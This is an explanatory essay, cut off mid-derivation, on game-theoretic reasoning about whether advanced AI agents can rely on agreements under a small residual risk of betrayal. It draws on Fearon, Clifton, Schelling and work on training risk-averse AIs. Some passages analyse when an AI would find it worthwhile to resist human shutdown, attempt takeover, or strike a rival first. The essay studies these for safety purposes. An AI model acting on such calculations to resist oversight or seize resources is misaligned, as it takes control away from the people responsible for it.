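# Whether highly capable agents can rely on cooperation when a small chance of betrayal remains

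## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Cooperation under a risk of betrayal is a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two agents would both gain by keeping an agreement, but neither can be certain that the other will keep it, and no court or police force can enforce it. Political scientists know the problem mainly from states on the edge of war. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up because advanced systems with different owners and goals may one day have to make agreements with one another, and a broken agreement between very powerful systems could be ruinous.

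Suppose two such systems, A and B, can both reach a large resource, such as a group of power plants and data centres, and all of it is worth 100 units to either one. They can share it or fight for it. They agree to split it evenly, and each thinks the other is 99% likely to keep the agreement. Should A rely on the agreement?

*Betrayal* (or defection) here means breaking an agreement, or attacking, while the other side is keeping to it. The 1% chance of betrayal that remains after every available assurance is the *residual risk of betrayal*, written p. The usual way to weigh such a risk is by *expected value*, the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. A gets 50 units of the resource if B keeps the agreement. Suppose A gets none if B betrays. Relying on B is then worth 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 0 = 49.5 units, close to the 50 it would be worth if B were certain to keep the agreement.

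But suppose a betrayal would also take everything A had before and leave it no chance to recover or hit back. This is a *total loss*. If A values it at −10,000, the sum becomes 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −50.5, and A would do better to give up the resource, even though its confidence in B hasn't changed.

So part of the question is arithmetic, but the harder part is explaining where the 1% comes from. Unlike a die roll or a storm, B's behavior depends on what B expects of A, which depends in turn on what A expects of B. A needs a little game theory to understand this.

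### Two small games

A's *best response* is the action that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing its action alone, even when the outcome is bad for both.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and their ranking determines the equilibria.

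| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the agreement | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| A betrays | 90, 0 | 30, 30 |

Game theorists call the payoff for betraying a cooperator T (90 here), for mutual cooperation R (50), for mutual betrayal P (30), and for cooperating with a betrayer S (0). If B keeps the agreement, A gets 90 by betraying and 50 by keeping it. If B betrays, A gets 30 by betraying and 0 by keeping it. Betrayal is therefore A's best response either way, and B's payoffs are the same. The only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which gives each agent 30, although both would prefer the 50 from mutual cooperation. A and B are both *committed betrayers*, meaning agents that prefer to betray whatever the other does.

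More intelligence won't help the players here, since better reasoning only makes them more certain to end up with 30 each. The 99% confidence also looks odd in this game, because A has no reason to expect B to keep the agreement unless something outside the payoff table, such as an enforceable contract, changes B's payoffs. If A did have that confidence, A would do best to betray B, for an expected payoff of 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 30 = 89.4, compared with 49.5 for keeping the agreement.

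Now change one number. Suppose a surprise attack damages so much of the resource that the attacker comes away with only 40.

| Stag hunt | B keeps the agreement | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A betrays | 40, 0 | 30, 30 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Keeping the agreement is now A's best response if B keeps it (50 against 40), and striking or arming is A's best response if B does the same (30 against 0). The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a poor one, and which one A and B reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A is 99% confident that B will keep the agreement, keeping it is worth 49.5 to A and striking is worth 39.9. At 50% confidence, keeping it is worth 25 and striking is worth 35, so A strikes, even though it has nothing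 to gain from B's ruin and would have been content to share.

If the total loss is restored, so that a betrayed agent gets −10,000 instead of 0, even 99% confidence that B will keep the agreement isn't enough for A to keep it. A's expected payoff is −50.5 for keeping the agreement and 39.9 for striking first. A also can't see which payoff table describes B. The 1% may be the chance that B is a committed betrayer, or the chance that B is a peaceable agent that strikes because it fears A will.

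### Why fighting is a puzzle at all

Both tables allow only two moves, but real disputants can also bargain, which makes it surprisingly hard to explain why they would ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), gave the problem its standard form. Wars are costly and both sides know this beforehand, so both should prefer some settlement that gives each what it could expect from the war, without the destruction.

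Suppose A and B can fight over a prize worth 100. A wins 60% of fights, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10. A fight is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. In general, if A wins with probability w and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize, are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the *bargaining range* for A's share runs from w − c<sub>A</sub> to w + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy.

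This does not require goodwill, similar goals or equal strength. If A won 95% of fights, the range would move and B would get very little, but still more than by fighting. The costs in the formula are measured relative to how much each side values the prize, so the same damage counts for less to a side that wants the prize more. If two AI systems both wanted it intensely, the range would be narrow, but it would still exist.

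Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers strong. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side can have a taste for gambling, so each must like getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize must be divisible. Fearon points out that side-payments and lotteries can split almost anything, and that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. The assumption about gambling deserves more suspicion for AI. Fearon defends it by observing that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. But this describes the people who tend to end up running states, and a training process may not produce AIs with the same caution.

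Fearon argues that the puzzle isn't solved by the obvious reply, that strong states take what they can because nobody polices the world. He accepts that the lack of a policeman leaves states free to attack, but it doesn't explain why two states that would both lose by fighting fail to find a deal that would spare them both.

### Four reasons why rational agents might fight anyway

Fearon's answer is that rational states fight because they hide information from one another or can't bind themselves to a deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends that answer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Clifton calls an agent rational if it maximises expected value according to its own preferences, and he calls conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. He traces costly conflict to private information,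 inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences that mean an agent loses little from conflict.

*Private information* is whatever one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side doesn't. Suppose the numbers above still hold, but A doesn't know whether B would lose 10 or 30 by fighting. B will accept any demand up to 70 if it would lose 10, and up to 90 if it would lose 30. A can safely demand 70, or it can demand 90 and risk a war worth 50 to A. If A thinks it 60% likely that B would lose 30, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than 70. So A rationally accepts a 40% chance of a war that both sides would regret.

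B can't convince A that it's the tougher type just by saying so, because the weaker type would say the same thing, and A knows it. Fearon shows that in this sort of bargaining, statements that have no consequences for the sender don't change the risk of war. His example is from July 1914. On the 21st, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Jagow, had told his ambassador in London three days earlier to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Signals that burden the sender, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but partly because they themselves raise the danger of war.

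Estimates of strength have the same problem. In 1904 Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even if it attacked at once. Those chances add up to well over 100 percent, and a disagreement that large can eliminate the bargaining range. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army better, but it couldn't correct the Russians by announcing how good its forces were, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

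*Inability to commit* is the problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Both prisoners would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but without one each does best to betray the other. The same problem leads to preventive attacks, in which one side strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later and can't trust the rival's promise of restraint. Clifton adds the case of two countries that want the same indivisible holy site. They could avoid war by drawing lots, but the loser would then have no reason to honour the result. Powell (2006) makes the general point that indivisible prizes don't explain war by themselves and are really commitment problems. In the holy site case, the lottery would work if the loser could be held to it.

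*Miscoordination* can wreck a bargain even when neither side has secrets and both can bind themselves completely. Suppose A and B simultaneously bind themselves to accept no less than 65 and 45, respectively, out of 100. Each demand is reasonable, because it would leave the other side better off than a war would. But the demands add up to 110, so the two agents fight. Clifton regards such incompatible commitments as a central route to catastrophe. Making promises more credible doesn't remove the danger and may add to it, since agents would also be unable to go back on rash promises. Conditional commitments, such as a commitment to renegotiate if the first demands clash, would help somewhat.

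*Conflict-prone preferences* shrink the range itself. Suppose A is spiteful and counts every unit B gets as half a unit lost to itself. War gives A 50 and B 30, so A scores it at 50 − 15 = 35. A now needs about 57 from a settlement to match that, instead of 50, so the range narrows from 50–70 to 57–70. If A cared only about B's ruin, it would accept no settlement that gave it less than 70, and the range would disappear. Clifton thinks such an extreme case is quite unlikely. He worries more about milder versions because training could produce them by accident. A process that keeps whichever systems do best *relative to their opponents* rewards an agent for giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's.

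Clifton claims that this list is complete for rational agents, apart from a few implausible edge cases, but his argument is informal, not a proof. The list treats each side as a single agent with a single set of preferences. Fearon explicitly makes the same simplification, setting aside leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer for it, though he considers such cases very important in practice.

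For A and B, the list divides the 1% into parts that need different remedies. Evidence about B would reduce A's doubt about what B wants. But if A knows what B wants now and fears that B will be tempted later, only something that binds B will help.

### Would very capable agents fight or bargain?

People disagree about whether sufficiently capable agents would get past these obstacles, and a 2017 thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, contains unusually stark versions of both positions. Its opening post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, argues that an AI system deciding whether to trust another system faces much the same problem as one deciding whether to trust a modified version of itself.

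One commenter replied that building a successor differs from meeting a stranger, because an agent knows what it has built but has only the stranger's word for what the stranger is. Any source code the stranger offers as proof may be fake. More advanced agents are better at faking, so on this view proof gets harder as capability grows, and the safe course is to destroy the other side first. The commenter summarized this as "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", where war meant trying to switch the other agent off, but admitted that the summary was too strong.

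Another participant flatly disbelieved this, arguing that war wastes resources and happens only when two sides disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would work out the likely result and divide the resources accordingly. If they couldn't agree on a forecast, they could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, after committing to accept the result. They could also hand everything over to a joint successor, a new agent built to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals.

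Participants in the thread tested this on a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI system whose only goal is more paperclips. They asked why anyone should share the universe with it if it can be switched off. The defender of bargaining answered that it should be switched off if that could be done without loss. But if the war would destroy some amount X of resources, merging and using half of X for paperclips would lose less. The sceptic objected that if a paperclip maximiser gets more when a war against it would do more damage, it will build weapons to increase that damage. Its rival will do the same, and an arms race can lead to war. The defender replied that rational agents would foresee the whole race, account for its losses in their bargain and skip it.

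They also disagreed about secrets. Suppose A has a hidden advantage that would be lost if A revealed it. B could promise A a larger share if an agreed procedure confirms the advantage. Someone objected in another comment that A gives something away merely by admitting the advantage exists, and that the advantage might itself be a way of cheating on promises. A participant who knew Fearon's article suspected that agents without enough information to bargain safely may also lack enough to agree safely on how to exchange information.

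Each side relies on a premise it hasn't justified. The person defending bargaining said that "sufficiently rational" agents should be able to bind themselves in advance. That assumes away one of the two obstacles Fearon found, and the same person conceded that we know almost nothing about how AI systems would bargain. The person predicting war moves too quickly from doubt to attack. A proof that might be fake leaves some risk, but striking first makes sense only if it is better than living with that risk, which depends on how large the risk is and how much the agent would lose by striking. Faking a proof is also not always possible. As someone noted in the thread, an agent that creates another inside its own test environment can look directly at the new agent's code, so much depends on who controls the inspection.

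Clifton takes a position between them. He takes seriously the idea that AGIs could let rivals inspect copies of themselves or build a successor bound to a treaty, but he gives reasons why they might not manage it. Redesigning oneself to be transparent takes time, and an agent that does so may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to build trustworthy successors. Some agents may also be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that require a great deal of computation.

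A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a more confident case for bargaining in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. The commenter argues that general models of conflict rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs, and that they hold up even when the parties differ greatly in power or goals, so there is no good reason to exempt AI from them. This is plausible as a claim about what usually happens, and it fits Fearon's result. But it doesn't resolve A's original difficulty. A already thought B was 99% likely to keep its word, and still had reason to refuse because betrayal would mean a total loss.

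## Working out how much risk of betrayal is acceptable

Whether a 1% risk of total loss is too much for A depends partly on what A can get by protecting itself instead of relying on its agreement with B. This option is A's *guarded fallback*, and G is its value. For example, A might give up the disputed resource or spend part of its own resources on defences. R and S are still the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for being betrayed.

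### The break-even probability

If B betrays with probability p, relying on B is worth (1 − p)R + pS. A should rely on B when this comes to more than G, and guard when it comes to less. The *break-even probability*, p\*, is the risk at which the two choices are equally good:

(1 − p\*)R + p\*S = G

The left side equals R − p\*(R − S), so

p\* = (R − G) / (R − S)

The numerator is what A gains by cooperating instead of guarding. The denominator is the difference in A's payoff between a kept agreement and a betrayal. R is 100 in all four cases below.

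| Situation | G | S | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal hurts, but A keeps a good deal | 80 | 60 | 50% |
| Total loss, with a decent fallback | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Total loss, with a fallback almost as good as cooperation | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| Total loss, with a poor fallback | 45 | 0 | 55% |

When guarding is worth 80, the acceptable risk of betrayal is 50% if A would survive the betrayal and 20% if A would lose everything. A should therefore be more careful in the second case, but 20% is still a large risk. If guarding is worth only 45, A should rely on B even if B is slightly more likely than not to betray it. A 1% risk is enough to change A's decision when guarding is worth 99, because A would then be risking 99 units to gain one.

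In the earlier example, the fallback was poor, but the break-even probability was still tiny because the possible loss was 200 times the possible gain. The agreement was worth 50 to A, giving up the resource was worth 0, and betrayal was worth −10,000. That makes p\* 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, so a 1% risk was about twice what A could accept. Unless the loss is far larger than the gain, or the fallback is nearly as good as cooperation, a tiny risk of betrayal shouldn't stop A from cooperating, even if betrayal would destroy A.

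### How small risks add up

An agreement to share power plants might run for decades, and B might have a chance to break it every day. If the risk of betrayal is p in every period, however long the agreement has lasted, the chance of at least one betrayal in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At 0.1% a period, this chance reaches 63% after 1,000 periods. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 periods, A would need the risk in each period to be about 0.001%.

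This assumes that the risk returns in full every period, which it may not. Suppose A thinks there is a 2% chance that B has been a committed betrayer all along. The total risk from this never exceeds 2%, however long the agreement lasts, because it doesn't exist if B isn't such an agent. Or suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every period as the two sides become more dependent on each other. It then adds up to about 0.2%, even if the agreement lasts forever. Accidents and changes of leadership are more like the 63% case, because getting through one year without them doesn't make the next year safer.

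The acceptable risk of betrayal also depends on how much an agent values the future. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that must decide whether to resist human control when humans might shut it down. Short-sighted agents in the model don't resist even under a considerable risk of shutdown, because they place too little value on the future they would lose. A far-sighted agent may find resistance worthwhile. In an invented example, an agent values each period 10% less than the one before, and a 0.1% risk of total loss per period reduces the value of its future by less than 1%. If the agent discounts by only 0.01% per period, the same risk reduces that value by about 91%.

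An agent can therefore treat every unit of resources as equally valuable and still be cautious, because running out would end all its later gains. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents in this position and finds that the pressure to survive can make them either risk-averse or risk-seeking. An agent could become risk-seeking if the safe option yields less than it needs to keep running, since a gamble may then be its only way to survive.

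But guarding also carries a risk that accumulates. B may attack A anyway, an arms race may lead to an accident, or A may fall behind rivals that cooperate with one another. Suppose A gains 100 per period from cooperating and 80 from guarding, and a total loss ends all later gains.

| A's choice for 1,000 periods | Risk of total loss per period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on B | 0.1% | about 63,200 |
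| Guard | none | 80,000 |
| Guard | 0.05% | about 62,900 |
| Guard | 0.1% | about 50,500 |

A should guard only if guarding is at most about half as dangerous as cooperating. Leaving out its risk makes guarding look much better than it is.

The formula for a single decision can include this risk. Let g be what the fallback is worth if it goes well, and q the chance that it ends in total loss anyway. Then G = (1 − q)g + qS, and the break-even probability becomes

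p\* = q + (1 − q)(R − g) / (R − S)

As long as cooperation is worth at least as much as a fallback that goes well, the acceptable risk of betrayal can't be lower than q. In the earlier example, if A would still face a 0.5% chance of ruin after giving up the resource, the break-even probability rises from about 0.5% to just under 1%, and the agreement A refused becomes almost an even choice.

### How the shape of an agent's values matters

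The discussion so far has assumed that an agent's values are *linear* in resources, so that 80 units are exactly 80% as good as 100. If its values are *concave*, each extra unit is worth less than the last, as with money for most people. *Bounded* values have a maximum that they can't exceed, however many resources the agent has. The table gives the break-even probability for agents that face the same quantities of resources but value them differently. Each agent gets 100 units if the agreement is kept and nothing if it is betrayed, and w is the amount of resources it ends up with.

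| How the agent values resources | Fallback of 80 units | Fallback of 45 units |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (w²) | 36% | 80% |
| Linear (w) | 20% | 55% |
| Concave (√w) | 11% | 33% |
| Concave and bounded (1 − e<sup>−w/20</sup>) | 1.2% | 10% |
| Logarithmic (ln w) | 0 | 0 |

The agent with bounded values is so cautious because 80 units already satisfy it almost completely. Taking the risk would endanger nearly everything it cares about for a very small improvement.

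A more extreme example comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to be cautious about resources. They consider an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its values were linear, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. If it instead has the bounded values 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>, with w in dollars, it prefers an offer of $394 to the attempt, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay. Because its values are bounded, a prize much larger than $394 adds little, so the AI picks whichever option is more likely to succeed.

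But by the same reasoning, no sum would be enough if the AI thought payment only 49% likely. Too much caution can also lead to small betrayals. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI with the values above would cooperate, but a much more cautious one would try to steal the $10.

Caution can lead A to accept or refuse an agreement with B, depending on the alternative. If the alternative is war, a cautious A takes the agreement, because war is usually riskier. But when A can protect itself without fighting, relying on B is the riskier choice, so caution makes A more likely to refuse.

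Logarithmic values are the extreme case of this, because they make every halving of resources an equal loss, whether from 100 units to 50 or from 2 to 1. Reaching zero would take infinitely many halvings, so a total loss is infinitely bad. The break-even probability is therefore zero, no matter how good the agreement is.

But an agent with these values could hardly do anything. Running a power plant, sending a message and even doing nothing all carry some remote chance of total loss, so every option has an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent has no way to choose between them.

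One repair is to have the agent minimise its chance of ruin first and use its other values only to break ties. The agent can then choose between options, but it would give up almost everything to reduce that chance by one in a billion. Forethought describes a case of such extreme caution, in which an AI that cared only about human welfare and was very averse to catastrophe might drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of something even worse.

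An agent could also ignore risks of ruin below some threshold, such as one in a million, but any threshold is arbitrary, and taking a million independent risks of that size gives a 63% chance of ruin.

A better reply is that losses are rarely complete. Suppose a betrayal leaves A with one unit instead of none. With a fallback of 80 and logarithmic values, A's break-even probability of betrayal is 4.8%. It falls to 2.4% if A keeps a hundredth of a unit, and to 1.2% if A keeps a millionth. So even a very small protected reserve makes an agreement possible.

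Forethought gives a similar reply for its cautious AIs. These AIs care almost as much about making a catastrophe less bad as about preventing one. If such an AI expects to receive and spend its payment in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe happens, it will follow instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. The payment isn't enough when the original risk is so small that an instruction could multiply it by 1,000.

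### How cautious AI systems are likely to be

An AI considering an attack faces a similar calculation. Suppose it would get 100 units from victory, nothing from defeat, and 45 from cooperation. If its values are linear, attacking is worthwhile when its chance of victory exceeds 45%. The threshold rises to 67% with the square-root values in the table and to 90% with the bounded ones.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI which might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less dangerous than analyses of very powerful AIs suggest. It is less likely to win, which also gives it less reason to fight when it could cooperate. If developers can't make AIs reliably safe, he suggests building ones whose wants take few resources to satisfy. Humans could also commit to narrowing the gap between what such an AI gets by cooperating and what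 it would get by winning.

How reassuring this is depends on how common concave values are. Shulman claims in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that very different goals lead to risk aversion over resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. But some simple goals seem to be exceptions. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has linear values if it can always make the same number from a ton of steel. Even an AI with modest goals might want far more resources than those goals require if it expects to have to defend itself. Clifton points out that risk-seeking preferences would make an agent more willing to risk the losses of conflict.

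Tests on current models give mixed results. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.49 in GPT-5.6, which was effectively risk neutral in that test. Newer models seem more likely to solve the problem by calculating the expected value.

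But four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. When a gamble had an expected value of $10, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure sum about 10% lower instead. At $10 million, it would accept 24% less. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to accepting about 8% less. Some models also behaved differently when they chose for someone else. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was much more cautious with a person's tokens than with its own, so a model that bargains for a human owner might refuse a risk it would take for itself.

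Models made risk-averse choices in stories with a stated point of no return, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank, and these choices hardly changed when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the stories. The researchers tentatively suggest that some models treat the threshold as something they must never cross, which would be closer to a rule against ruin than to a calculation of expected value. However, every gamble in the study had even odds, so we can't infer how these models would treat a 1% chance of losing everything. The researchers also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

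Developers may be able to train AIs to be cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this and found that caution learned at low stakes carried over only partly to astronomically high ones. Forethought calls the same result substantial though imperfect. The result leaves open whether the caution would hold in a real conflict, which nobody can safely stage as a test.

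Advanced AIs also may not maximise expected value. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the common, simple argument that they will have to because others could otherwise exploit them. The break-even probability would still be a good guide for A if its goal is to maximise expected value, but it would be a less reliable forecast of what B will do.

### Why most human disputes are less dangerous

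People rely on one another when the risk of betrayal is much higher than 1%, and they are usually right to. A company cheated by a supplier can go to court, and insurance may cover part of the loss. In the case with a fallback of 80 and a betrayal value of 0, the break-even probability was 20%. If the company can pay 3 units for insurance that returns 60 after a betrayal, R becomes 97, S becomes 57, and the break-even probability rises to 42.5%. These protections don't help a victim that the betrayal destroys, because it can no longer bring a claim.

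States also have ways of limiting their losses. Fazal (2022) notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that the International Court of Justice settled a long-running territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar that had involved military force. She also gives figures for *state death*, which she defines as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

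That was a serious risk. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so a typical state had roughly a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year. Over 130 years, a constant risk of that size gives a 48% chance of disappearing. This is only a rough average, but it is close to what happened. Fazal reports in *State Death* that about half of the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist.

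Even so, state death is often not a total loss. Poland disappeared from the map for more than a century and came back. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, which suggests that roughly one in eight states died violently and did not return. A state's people and institutions may also outlast it. Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death has almost stopped since 1945. She credits a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to establish, but warns in a later essay that the norm is crumbling.

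Her 2004 study also found only a weak connection between a state's power and its survival, whereas states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would seize the state between them, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Guarding itself may have been a poor fallback for such a state.

These figures depend on what counts as a state. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, includes political groups that control territory without diplomatic recognition, and finds far more deaths. Lemke, too, finds no connection between strength and survival. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) adds that defeat raises the risk of death and that the norm since 1945 appears to have helped unrecognised groups even more than sovereign states. The wider count may be the better comparison for AI agents, which wouldn't start with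 diplomatic recognition.

Nuclear war is the main exception to survivable defeats. Courts and insurers might not survive a large nuclear exchange, and a destroyed country might have no population left to restore it. Fazal wants other countries to defend the norm against conquest, but thinks that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty is probably not worth a third world war, especially one that could go nuclear. She accepts that holding back leads to bloodshed, but prefers that poor fallback to a chance of an enormous loss.

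### Would an AI's loss be total?

An AI might survive a betrayal more easily than a person or a government because it could keep copies of itself on computers that B doesn't know about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy survives and eventually regains 40 units. A then expects 20 units after a betrayal instead of 0, and with a fallback of 80, the break-even probability of betrayal rises from 20% to 25%.

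But a copy of A saved on a disk is useful only if somebody runs it and it has enough resources to achieve something. If B now controls all the power plants and data centres, a surviving copy may be worth almost nothing to A. Copies may also share a weakness that lets B disable all of them at once.

The acceptable risk also depends on what each copy cares about. Forethought distinguishes copies that value resources going to one another as much as their own from copies that don't care about one another at all. If A's copies care about one another in this way, losing one is a small setback, but if each cares only about itself, a backup doesn't help the copy that B destroys.

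Having many copies can also make risk easier to bear. If 1,000 copies of A each face a separate 1% chance of ruin, about 990 will survive, so the overall result is fairly predictable. With many kinds of concave values, the copies would do best to agree to take risks that each would refuse alone. This doesn't hold for Forethought's bounded values, because an agent with those values that dislikes one such gamble also dislikes a series of independent ones. Whatever the agent's values, the risks don't average out if a single betrayal by B would reach every copy.

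Partly shared goals also reduce the loss from betrayal. Suppose A and B both want to cure diseases but disagree about everything else, and A values what B would do with captured resources at 30. With a fallback of 80, A's break-even probability of betrayal is 20/70, or about 29%. If B would use the resources for something A hates, S falls below zero, and A should accept less risk than if B would destroy everything.

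The acceptable risk also depends heavily on who bears the loss. An AI that negotiates for a company can lose all the resources under its control while the company survives, sues and trains a replacement. If A has adopted the company's goals, that isn't a total loss for A either. The danger is greatest for an AI that holds resources for its own purposes or whose owners would be ruined along with it.

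### How the calculation goes wrong

A's 1% was only a guess, though using it in a formula can make it look like a measurement. Suppose A is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it has badly misjudged B and the risk is 20%. For a single decision, A should use the average risk, which is about 2.1%. If the fallback is worth 99, A should guard, even though its most likely estimate is a tenth of the break-even probability.

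A good record doesn't prove that the risk of betrayal is low enough. If B has kept 300 similar agreements and broken none, A can rule out risks much above 1% with reasonable confidence, but B would need to have kept about 3,000 for A to do the same for 0.1%. Both estimates assume that B has no special reason to betray A this time, and a very large prize may give it one.

Nuclear war presents the same difficulty. No two states have fought one since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for those 77 years would have been about 93%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 46%. The record somewhat favors the lower figure but can't rule out the higher one. Over another century, the chance of war would be about 10% at the lower figure and 63% at the higher.

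The value of a total loss is often a guess as well. In A's case, −10,000 gave a break-even probability of about 0.5%. If A had chosen −1,000, the break-even probability would have been 4.8%, and A would have accepted the agreement. When a guess can reverse the decision, it is more useful for A to find the value at which its decision changes than to argue over the exact value.

The calculation so far has also treated p as fixed, but A's precautions may change it, because B is also deciding what to do based on what it expects from A. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* argues that humans who expect a misaligned AI to turn on them will try to shut it down first. B may likewise see A's new defences as preparations for an attack, in which case guarding would raise the risk that A was trying to avoid.

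## Allowing for the other side's fear

When one side's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, both can end up armed even though neither wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. A's 1% estimate of the chance of betrayal is therefore too low if it leaves out the chance that B will break the agreement out of fear.

### Fear between two rational players

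In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack can grow because each side fears what the other fears, even when both sides calculate carefully rather than panic. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) illustrated the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

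Schelling rejected the approach of combining separate estimates of the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder does, and the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does. He rejected it because nothing in the situation determines the later numbers, so each would be a new guess.

He instead gave each side a single, openly known probability of attacking after deciding not to, whether by mistake or through irrationality. In his example, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. If the probability of an irrational attack is 20% on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so both decide to hold back. Thinking about the other side's fear doesn't raise the risk above 20%, because each can see that the other has done the same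 calculation and reached the same answer.

If the probability is 80% on each side, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back only 0.04, so both attack. The limit is 50% in this example and 1 − h in general, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. One unreliable side is enough to cause a war. If B's probability is 80% and A's is 20%, A attacks in self-defence, and B, expecting this, attacks too.

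The risk in this model either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. He also found that being able to surprise the other side can leave an agent worse off. If A's probability is 20% and B's is 60%, A decides to attack, B does the same, and both get 0. If B could see that A was unable to surprise it, both would hold back and A's expected payoff would be 0.08.

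He did find ways for the risk to grow gradually. Nervous people become more likely to shoot as they get more frightened, and a group that decides by vote may become more likely to choose war as more of its members get frightened. But a single, calm decision-maker can have the same problem if it relies on an imperfect warning system. Suppose A watches its networks for signs of an attack by B and must decide how much evidence to require before hitting back. If A requires less evidence, it will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms. When A thinks an attack has become more likely, A rationally requires less evidence. This makes A more likely to attack B by mistake, so B requires less evidence as well.

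Both then end up with more sensitive warning systems than they would choose together. In the symmetrical version of the model, they would do best to agree to have none. But such agreements are hard to enforce, because the amount of evidence each side requires is part of its emergency plan, which the other side can't see.

### How arming can spread

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that fear can also spread among rational players who never have a false alarm. The players in their model don't know how willing the other side is to arm. Suppose A and B have agreed not to build weapons, and each must now decide whether to arm without seeing what the other does. Three numbers determine the payoffs:

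- c is what arming costs an agent. Each agent knows its own cost but not the other's.
- μ is what an agent gains by being the only one armed.
- d is what an agent loses by being caught unarmed.

| | The other stays unarmed | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0 | −d |
| Arm | μ − c | −c |

Every agent's cost is below d, so any agent arms if it is sure the other will. An agent with a cost below μ arms even if it is sure the other won't, which makes it a committed betrayer. Every other agent does best when nobody arms.

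If the other side arms with probability p, an agent does better by arming when c is less than μ + (d − μ)p. It breaks even when p equals (c − μ)/(d − μ).

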